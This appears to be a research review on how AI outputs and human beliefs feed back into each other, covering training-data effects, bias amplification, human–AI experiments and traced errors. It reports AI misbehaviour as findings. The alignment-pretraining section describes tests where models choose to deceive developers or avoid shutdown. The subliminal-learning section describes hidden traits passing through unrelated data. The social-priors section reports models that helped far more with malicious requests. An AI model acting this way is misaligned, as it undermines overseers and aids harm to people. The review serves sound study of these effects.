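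Characters who resembled an AI assistant had more influence. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. AI editing may make people's writing sound more like an assistant's, which could give it more influence on later models, though the experiment did not test this.

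### What models learn about their users

*Social Priors* concerns descriptions of how people use chatbots, which AI companies and journalists already publish. For each of 1,625 realistic uses, such as a researcher surveying a field, the researchers had a language model write matching documents in four versions. The versions differed in the motive they gave most users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals, or just finishing the task. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-32B, each on about 12,000 documents from a single version.

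The trained models played a trust game, in which a model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. After seeing ten past exchanges in which a person had returned little, models trained on documents about exploitative users sent that person an average of $0.08. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. Models trained on documents about helpful users sent about $4.30 to the person and $5.40 with the device. So the first group distrusted people rather than being cautious with money in general. A second model, OLMo, showed a smaller gap after the same training, sending $1.50 to the person and $3.50 with the device.

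Models trained on exploitative users also inferred bad intentions from 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions.

In another test, five AI agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so the agents could each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. Groups of five agents without the special training always lasted the full 12 months. When the researchers replaced one agent in each group with one trained on helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted. When the replacement was trained on exploitative users, none did, and the fish ran out after 3.7 months on average.

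The paper argues that such descriptions may become self-fulfilling, because reports on how people use today's models will help train the next ones. One of its results suggests how this could happen. On a scale of how much help a model gives, models trained on descriptions of exploitative users scored 0.79 for harmless requests, a little below the original model's 0.87. For malicious requests they scored 0.27, far above the original's 0.03. If a company released such a model, people could misuse it more easily, and later reports would have more misuse to describe. The experiments show that descriptions of users can change a model, but no people took part, so they didn't test whether the changed model would change its users.

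### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also learn traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their basic experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

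The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it produces. Training the student on those numbers adjusts its parameters in a similar direction, which, because the two models started out the same, also shifts the student towards preferring cats. In an unrelated model, the same adjustment may have nothing to do with cats. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that the trait mostly did not pass through numbers unless teacher and student shared a base model.

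*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account. It identifies the internal direction that matched a trait in one version of OLMo-3. This direction helped predict numbers that a sibling version produced under the influence of the same trait, though less well than the sibling's own direction did. It did not transfer this way between model families.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but that it can occur without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers after training. The Llama-family student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning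 Through Pretraining*, found a similar contrast in smaller models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points, compared with 14% of students and typically 2.5 points when the architectures differed.

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. If it did, subliminal learning would hardly matter for pretraining, which adjusts every parameter. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained the whole model.

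Subliminal learning therefore matters most when a developer trains a new model on the output of its own earlier ones, as OpenAI did in the goblin case. When people write about a chatbot's answer in their own words, they probably destroy most of the hidden statistical pattern. But ordinary text is less reassuring than numbers, because Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed through it between different model families, even after researchers had filtered it.

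### When retraining amplifies a bias

A model can learn a bias without making it larger. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the δ in their limit on bias is small, which means its models are about as biased as the data they were trained on.

In the paper's example of nurses and doctors, a model that labels everyone a nurse raises the share of photographs labelled "nurse" from 67% to 83% once it has labelled as many new photographs as the dataset already contained. Random labels drawn in the data's original proportions avoid this, but they are right only 56% of the time, while always answering "nurse" is right 67% of the time. A developer who rewards accuracy alone will therefore tend to get the model that amplifies the bias.

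Some models match the spread of their data without choosing at random. An image classifier that fits its training set exactly behaves roughly as if it gave each new photograph the label of the most similar old one, so if a third of the old labels are "doctor", about a third of the new ones will be too. Taori and Hashimoto used this to stabilise a language model that searched for the most probable text. When they deliberately overfitted it to its training set, its toxicity and repetition grew much less from round to round.

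Stability does not remove a slant that is already in the data. If a fifth of the text about vitamins overrates them by 10 points and the rest is accurate, a faithful model will overrate them by 2 points. Retraining alone will neither increase nor reduce this error.

### How much text it takes

A faithful model should respond in proportion to the share of slanted text, yet several experiments found large effects from about 1%.

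| Experiment | Slanted share of training text | Measured behaviour | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Story Imprinting*, fine-tuning | 1.7% of stories | Harmful advice after an insult | 0.9% | 16% |
| *Social Priors*, fine-tuning | 1% of tokens | Agreement that users are exploitative | 13.3% | 64.4% |
| Tice and colleagues, pretraining | About 1% of tokens, on AI behaving badly | Choice of the misaligned action | 45% | 51% |
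| Tice and colleagues, pretraining | About 1% of tokens, on AI behaving well | Choice of the misaligned action | 45% | 9% |

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens to test whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. Other AI models wrote the documents about AI that the researchers added to the training data. In the tests, the model chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

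A 1% share of the training data is more than it sounds, because its effect probably depends on how much of the text on the same subject it makes up. Most web pages don't mention the motives of chatbot users, so the documents added in the fine-tuning experiment may have been nearly all the text about those motives that the model was trained on. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data as being about AI or hostile non-human minds, so their extra 1% was roughly a tenth of all text on the subject. For each main test question, they had also written roughly 2,800 matching documents about AI behaving badly and 2,800 about AI behaving well. On questions without matching documents, the text about AI behaving badly had no effect, but the text about AI behaving well still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%.

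The timing of the text also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of pretraining, they got most of the benefit, even though these documents made up less than 0.1% of all the text. Developers often save their best data for this stage, so if their filters rate polished AI-edited pages highly, those pages could have a disproportionate influence.

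Some of the evidence comes from ordinary text rather than specially written documents. When the researchers removed the web text that their filter had flagged, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, studied another kind of real text, state-coordinated media. They found it in open training sets, ran pretraining experiments and audited commercial models, and concluded that government control of the media already influences what models write. Such media resemble AI-shaped text in that many outlets repeat a message from a single source.

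None of these experiments establishes the smallest share of such documents that has an effect in pretraining. *Social Priors* tested shares from 0.1% to 100% in fine-tuning and reports a shift in belief at 1%, but Tice and colleagues tested only one share throughout pretraining, with one training run for each version. A slant that people pick up from chatbots would also usually be milder than these documents and mixed with opposing views. A pretraining experiment closer to a real belief loop would vary the share of mildly slanted text on one subject while keeping the accurate text on that subject.

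### Whether post-training overrides it

Post-training can weaken or even reverse the effects of pretraining. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that training on examples of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Some of their other ways of adding the same kind of text did leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

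Post-training can also change a model's views on subjects that have little to do with safety. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) compared the answers that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave to a psychological questionnaire before and after post-training. Its scores on whether the world is good, safe and alive were within the typical human range before post-training, and all three were below it afterwards. Meta had no obvious reason to want a gloomier model, so the change was probably a side effect.

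On political questions, post-training seems to reinforce the stances models learn in pretraining more than it overrides them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the stances of three families of open models on eight policy issues with the stances in their training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 and was already strong in two of the three families before post-training. The pretraining data had about 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, and the post-training data available for one family had 4.5 to 6.3 times as many.

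The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The stances in the pretraining sets were so similar (average correlation 0.96) that each model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also point out that a correlation cannot show that changing the data would change the model.

Developers can override only the slants they notice. Tice and colleagues found that post-training made their best-behaved model slightly worse. They attribute this to the safety examples, which covered dangerous requests from users but not deception or power-seeking by the AI. Developers are even less likely to have written examples that correct a slant about vitamin D.

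## What happens when the loop runs all the way round?

Experiments on what people adopt from AI and experiments on what models learn from text each cover half of a belief loop. Researchers can't simply multiply the two results to get a loop gain, because the studies used different biases, people and models. A better test follows one bias from people to an AI and back to people.

### An experiment with sad faces

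Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran the full loop with a slight error in how people judge faces. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces in it were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" slightly more than half the time.

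The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements and had it judge 300 new groups. Next, 50 new participants judged faces on their own for 150 trials and with the AI for another 300. In each trial with the AI, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. The researchers were mainly interested in the first answer, which shows what participants had learned from the AI in earlier trials.

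| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" (true share 50%) |
|---|---|
| First participants | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their judgements | 65.3% |
| New participants, alone | 49.9% |
| New participants with the AI, first 50 trials | 50.7% |
| New participants with the AI, last 50 trials | 61.4% |

The AI exaggerated the bias because it learned from inconsistent human judgements, which were right only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained the classifier on correct labels but switched 3% of them to "sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias without adding to it. When they used random labels, 53% of them "sad", it classified every group as sad. This is the same problem as with the nurses and doctors.

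People had also been correcting the bias on their own. The first participants answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first 25 trials and 51.9% after that. So the AI learned what was largely a beginner's mistake and passed it on to people who had already stopped making it.

### The human-only comparison

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the AI. Fifty participants studied 100 of the first group's judgements and then judged ten new groups of faces. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 participants then worked with these answers and did not become significantly more biased.

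This comparison alone can't show whether people learn more readily from AI, because the human partners were less biased than the AI. The researchers therefore ran two more versions with 50 participants each, describing the AI as a person in one and the people as an AI in the other.

| Whose answers participants saw | How the researchers described the source | Rise in "more sad" answers (points) | Changed answer after a disagreement |
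|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

Participants changed their answers two to three times as often when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI rather than a person. Their lasting bias depended on the answers they saw as well as on whether those answers were described as coming from an AI or a person. The AI's answers were both more biased and more consistent than people's.

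### The loop gain in the experiment

The paper doesn't give a loop gain, but a rough one can be calculated from these figures. People's bias was 3.1 points at the start. After one trip round the loop, it averaged 6.3 points, and it was 11.4 in the last 50 trials. The gain was therefore between about 2 and 3.7, well above the threshold of 1. Uptake was about 0.4 on average and 0.75 at the end. Return was about 5, because the AI was five times as biased as the people it learned from. The simple loop formula treats return as a fraction, so it doesn't allow for a model that exaggerates what it learns.

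With a gain of 2, the bias would double on every trip round the loop until nearly every answer was "sad". But Glickman and Sharot ran only one trip, and didn't train a second AI on the last participants' judgements. Their setup also favoured a high gain, because the AI learned only from inconsistent human answers and always gave an unqualified verdict. A language model that also learns from accurate text and can report disagreement should have a much lower gain.

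Participants also saw the AI's answer after each trial and not the correct one, which makes a bad adviser harder to discount.

### Accurate advice and biased pictures

In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. Each person did 30 trials with each of three programs. One was always right, one gave estimates about 25 points too high, and one made random errors. The biased program raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

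The effects were larger in follow-ups where 50 people used only one program for five blocks of trials. People who used the biased program overestimated by 5.0 points, while those who used the accurate one reduced their error by 3.6. This supports the idea that the loop can correct error, since people learned from good and bad advice in the same way. People said the accurate program had influenced them more, but the two had about equal influence.

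Uptake was only about 0.2 even in the longer version, perhaps because a 25-point error is easy to notice. The researchers wrote the three programs by hand, so this experiment tested only the half of the loop in which AI influences people.

A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing these pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after, moving about a ninth of the way towards the generator's 85%. The choices of a comparison group that saw abstract patterns hardly changed. Again, this experiment didn't include the step in which the AI learns from people.

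### Later experiments on the same effect

Glickman and Sharot replicated some of their own results, and other researchers have tested the step in which AI influences people. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* gave participants simulated AI recommendations that either reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes. People's decisions shifted in the direction of the recommendations, and a second experiment with about twice as many people per group confirmed this. Participants could see the recommendations while deciding, so the result doesn't show how they would have decided afterwards without them.

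*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants classified tissue samples with an AI that was wrong about one kind of sample, then continued without it. Those who had been warned that the AI could make errors were less likely to acquire its bias. However, warnings didn't help people who used biased writing assistants.

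None of these later experiments repeats the full loop from people to a trained AI and back. Glickman and Sharot also do not establish how long the acquired bias lasts.

### Chains of learners

Psychologists studied similar processes long before chatbots. In a transmission chain, each participant learns from what the previous one produced, as in the game of telephone. When the chain passes on something that people must learn, such as a language, researchers call the process iterated learning.

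Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up if everyone in them reasons by Bayes' rule. Each learner begins with a prior, *P*(*h*), which is the probability they give to each hypothesis *h* before seeing any data. After seeing data *d* from the previous learner, they calculate the posterior

*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

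Each learner adopts a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely they find it, so someone who finds a claim 90% likely adopts it nine times in ten. They then use that hypothesis to produce the data for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in the long run, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis is simply its prior probability. The original data make no difference. The main step of the proof is short. Suppose that one generation's hypotheses already follow the prior. Their data then occur with probability *P*(*d*), and the chance that someone in the next generation adopts *h* is

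Σ *P*(*h* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

where the sums run over all possible data. So once a chain reaches the prior it stays there. It will always get there as long as no hypothesis is a trap, meaning one that learners can enter but never leave. A trap of this kind would be a form of lock-in.

An invented example shows how quickly the truth can disappear. Suppose everyone in a chain starts out 70% sure that a vitamin prevents colds, and each person hears one report from the person before, which is reversed a fifth of the time. Someone who hears that the vitamin works becomes 90% sure that it does, and someone who hears that it doesn't remains 37% sure. If the first person knows that the vitamin is useless, the second has a 48% chance of believing it works, the third 63%, the fourth 68% and the fifth 69%.

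Clearer messages slow this drift but don't change where it ends. If only 1% of reports are reversed, the fifth person has a 12% chance of believing in the vitamin, but the fifty-first has a 64% chance.

Experiments with people have supported the theory. In one, described in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), each participant learned how two quantities were related and passed examples to the next person. Within four generations, the chains had settled on a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first person had seen. The paper also cites work that found similar behaviour in learners that don't use Bayes' rule but adjust step by step, which is closer to how language models train.

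### What the theory predicts for AI

A language model's prior is the text it tends to produce when a prompt gives it little to go on. The theory predicts that if a model keeps rewriting its own output, the text will drift towards that prior. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* found something similar when AI systems repeatedly turned pictures into text and text into pictures.

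Chains of learners with different priors are harder to predict, because the proof assumes that everyone has the same prior. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations of such chains. Half the learners expected about 9% of sentences to follow a grammatical rule and needed a lot of evidence to change their minds. The others expected 67% and changed their minds easily. The average expectation was 38%, but the chain settled at 27%, because the flexible learners shifted towards the stubborn ones.

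In a second simulation, jurors voted one after another, and each could see the previous vote. Half ignored it and had a 40% chance of voting for the plaintiff. The other half gave it a lot of weight and would have had a 60% chance on their own. The chance of a vote for the plaintiff settled at 43%, close to the preference of the jurors who ignored others. When all the jurors gave the previous vote a lot of weight, the chance rose from 60% to 67%, because they treated each other's votes as new evidence although everyone had heard the same trial. The same double counting, on a larger scale, is behind the lock-in theorem.

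Navarro and colleagues' result suggests that an AI will dominate a mixed chain if it changes less than the people around it, though they do not discuss AI. The AI in the faces experiment fits this description because it never changed its answers. Within a conversation, a chatbot can adapt more than its user does, and Blevins found that ChatGPT adopts its users' words much more than they adopt its. But its parameters stay the same from one user to the next, so millions of people talk to a chatbot with the same prior.

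The theory also describes chains in which people learn only from each other. Navarro and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if learners also get information from the world, the chain ends up reflecting that information as well as the prior. People in the vitamin example could avoid most of the drift if some of them read the results of a trial.

### A machine discovery that people kept

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI improved what people passed on. The 1,155 participants earned points by choosing ten moves through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but most people avoid early losses.

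The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had practised on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew some might be machines, but not which.

In the human-only populations, one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, people learned it from the machines every time. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of the 15 mixed populations, although only the first generation included machines. In each later generation of the mixed populations, between 30% and 50% of participants could explain in writing that they accepted losses on purpose, which means many of them were not just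 copying moves.

In the first generation that learned from others, people in mixed populations scored about 405 points more than people in human-only populations. By the last generation, this advantage had shrunk to about 229 points.

The machines' advantage depended on the scores. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose to learn from a machine because the scores showed that the machines had done better. In a computer simulation of the experiment, the advantage disappeared when learners picked a teacher at random. The participants who judged faces had no scores to show them that the AI was biased. The two experiments suggest that AI links improve a chain when people can see which answers work, but can distort it otherwise.

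The machines had learned by playing the game, not from human text, and they didn't retrain on what people did. The experiment therefore tests whether a good idea can survive in a human population, but it doesn't include a later AI learning that idea from people.

### Chains that write stories

Stories have no correct answer, so researchers look at their quality and how much they differ from one another. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person did each stage, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did them all. Independent readers then rated the stories.

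Stories from all-AI chains scored 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for stories from all-human chains. But the AI stories were less diverse, scoring 0.19 against 0.53 for the human stories on a scale where 0 means that stories from the same prompt are identical in meaning. Two separate AI chains produced stories in which a researcher treated a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

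When revising, people often removed or transformed parts of the plot, while AI mostly paraphrased and elaborated on what was already there. Human stories became more alike over the two revisions, with diversity falling by 0.11. In one chain, a draft had strayed from the prompt and was about a young man asleep on a bench, and the next person brought it back by making him an AI waking up for the first time. AI stories became slightly more varied, but paraphrasing may account for some of that increase.

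Li and colleagues then put a person in one role of an otherwise all-AI chain. A human planner made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and the later AI stages preserved the added variety. Human revisers also increased variety, but readers found the resulting stories less creative. Human writers and reviewers had less effect on variety.

The first person in a chain had a lasting influence. Under Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, the starting point eventually stops mattering, but these chains had only six stages, and an AI that mainly paraphrases passes on most of what it receives. A person who contributes an idea early can therefore have more influence than one who tries to change a finished draft.

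The researchers also had trouble keeping AI out of the human chains. They dropped 40 of 467 stories. For some, the contributors had used AI or imported text. Others were the same story, about a dragon and a world without pain, appearing in different chains, and the rest built on one of these dropped stories. A company that collects human writing for training would face the same problem without a record of every keystroke.

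### When AI adds variety

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern. They placed people, GPT-4o or a mixture of the two on a five-by-five grid, where each contributor chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Every network began with the same short story about John, whose cat has been playing with his lost key. The experiment ran for 25 rounds and involved 879 people.

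The all-AI network's stories were the most diverse at first and on average, but became less diverse over time. The all-human network's stories were the least diverse on average, because people kept writing about John, the cat and the keys. The AI dropped these and moved towards writing about the cosmos, using words such as "celestial" and "dreams". The mixed network's stories started with little diversity but gained the most, and were the most diverse by the end. They were not rated as more creative than the human ones, although their ratings improved over the 25 rounds.

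The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Li and colleagues' human chains began with separate plans, whereas Shiiku and colleagues started everyone from the same story, and people stayed close to it. Li and colleagues also measured diversity by comparing the meaning of whole stories, while Shiiku and colleagues compared the words in them. An AI that introduces new words can raise the word-based measure even if its plots are all alike.

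The result for mixed networks needs to be replicated, because a second mixed network might have developed differently. A grid of 25 positions over 25 rounds allows 625 contributions, the same number as in the all-human condition. Each condition was therefore a single network, and the stories within it depended on one another.

Researchers have tested the loop less with opinions than with stories. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* mentions preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks of people and AI. The WildChat study of ChatGPT users looked for signs of the whole loop outside the laboratory, but couldn't separate them from other effects of a new model version.

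### The phrase that survived correction

Another kind of evidence comes from tracing what has happened to particular errors outside experiments. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is one of the best-documented examples. A Russian chemist who investigates scientific fraud under a pseudonym first reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers.

The paper came out before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have supplied the phrase, though GPT-3 already existed and could have. But Retraction Watch reports that the paper matched a Telegram advertisement offering places on its author list. That is a sign of a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale. A paper mill might have copied the phrase from an earlier paper without using AI.

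Other publishers besides Elsevier also acted. In 2024, Springer Nature retracted the paper discussed on PubPeer because of several problems, including nonstandard phrases. MDPI changed the wording in a different paper to "scanning electron microscopy".

The models were harder to correct. When Snoswell and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 one of the original passages, it rated continuations with the nonsense phrase 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. They point out that filtering the phrase out of the training data would also remove articles explaining that it is an error.

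### An invented citation

ChatGPT said the nonexistent paper credited to Williamson was real and pointed to a web page that cited it. Here, published text demonstrably supported a false AI answer, a step that is missing from the story of the microscopy phrase. This happened through live search and required no training. But the error may have started with people, since some of the papers that cite the reference are dated before ChatGPT's release, and authors could have copied it from each other's bibliographies.

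The fake studies of the invented disease "bixonimania" have a known origin. Peer-reviewed articles cited them after chatbots had described the disease as real, but the order of events doesn't prove that a chatbot led the researchers to the studies. The researchers might have found them with an ordinary search.

### Machine translation in small-language Wikipedias

Wikipedia has editions in hundreds of languages, some with very few active editors. Someone who doesn't speak a language well can still machine-translate an article into it. If the translation is bad and nobody fixes it, later models learn the language partly from that text. For a language with little other text online, a few thousand such articles could be a large share of the training data.

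Experiments support the first step of this argument. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had language models repeatedly translate text into other languages and back. Distortion often grew as the chains became longer or used more languages. It also depended partly on how similar the other language was to the original and how common it was in the models' training data. The models were not retrained on their translations, so the experiment doesn't show that errors in one generation of models make the next generation worse.

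Filters would also struggle with these articles, since AI-text detectors can do poorly in languages other than English.

The table compares this likely route with the two traced errors.

| Link | "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Invented citation | Machine-translated Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the error | Faulty scans documented, mistranslation probable | Unknown, possibly before chatbots | Distortion documented in AI-only experiments |
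| AI output repeats it | Documented | Documented | Inferred for later models |
| People publish it because of AI | Inferred | Inferred | Follows when an editor posts a faulty translation |
| Published text influences AI again | Inferred | Documented through live search | Inferred |
| Correction | Some papers corrected, later models still affected | Exposed publicly, which doesn't amend the papers that cite it | Depends on editors who know the language |

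No column shows a fully documented loop. The microscopy phrase and the citation both lack evidence for the same step, in which a person takes an error from an AI and publishes it. Usually only the author knows whether that happened, and an author who bought a paper or invented a reference has good reason not to say.

### Why these errors circulated, and how common they are

All three cases involve subjects on which there is little text. Hardly anyone had written the words around "vegetative electron microscopy", there was no real paper to contradict the invented citation, and some languages have few articles of any kind. A few faulty texts can then make up most of what a model learns from or a search engine finds on the subject. By contrast, an error about the boiling point of water would have to compete with thousands of correct statements.

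Few expert readers could object, either. The microscopy phrase got past reviewers and editors at several journals. Someone who checks whether a reference is relevant may never check whether it exists. In a small language, only a few people may have both the ability and the time to correct an article.

But these cases can't show how often errors circulate, because people found them by noticing something strange. Both the phrase and the citation have exact wording that someone can search for. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that looks for signs of fraud, scans 130 million articles a week and now flags the microscopy phrase, but it can only find errors that someone has already added to its list. An exaggerated claim about a vitamin might appear in thousands of wordings, many of them written by people who never used a chatbot.

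There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers write about errors that spread, and nobody has much reason to describe a chatbot's mistake that a reader spotted and soon forgot. We can therefore learn little from the known cases about the total number of errors in circulation, and even less about what share of AI errors reach a later model.

Researchers could estimate that share by drawing a random sample of false claims from a chatbot's answers, rather than starting with famous errors. They would record how common each claim was at the time, then search for it in new publications and later models' answers over several years. They would also need to track similar false claims the chatbot had not made, since some errors spread without AI. If none of 300 sampled claims passed from the chatbot into publications and then into later models' answers, the true rate would probably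 be below 1%.
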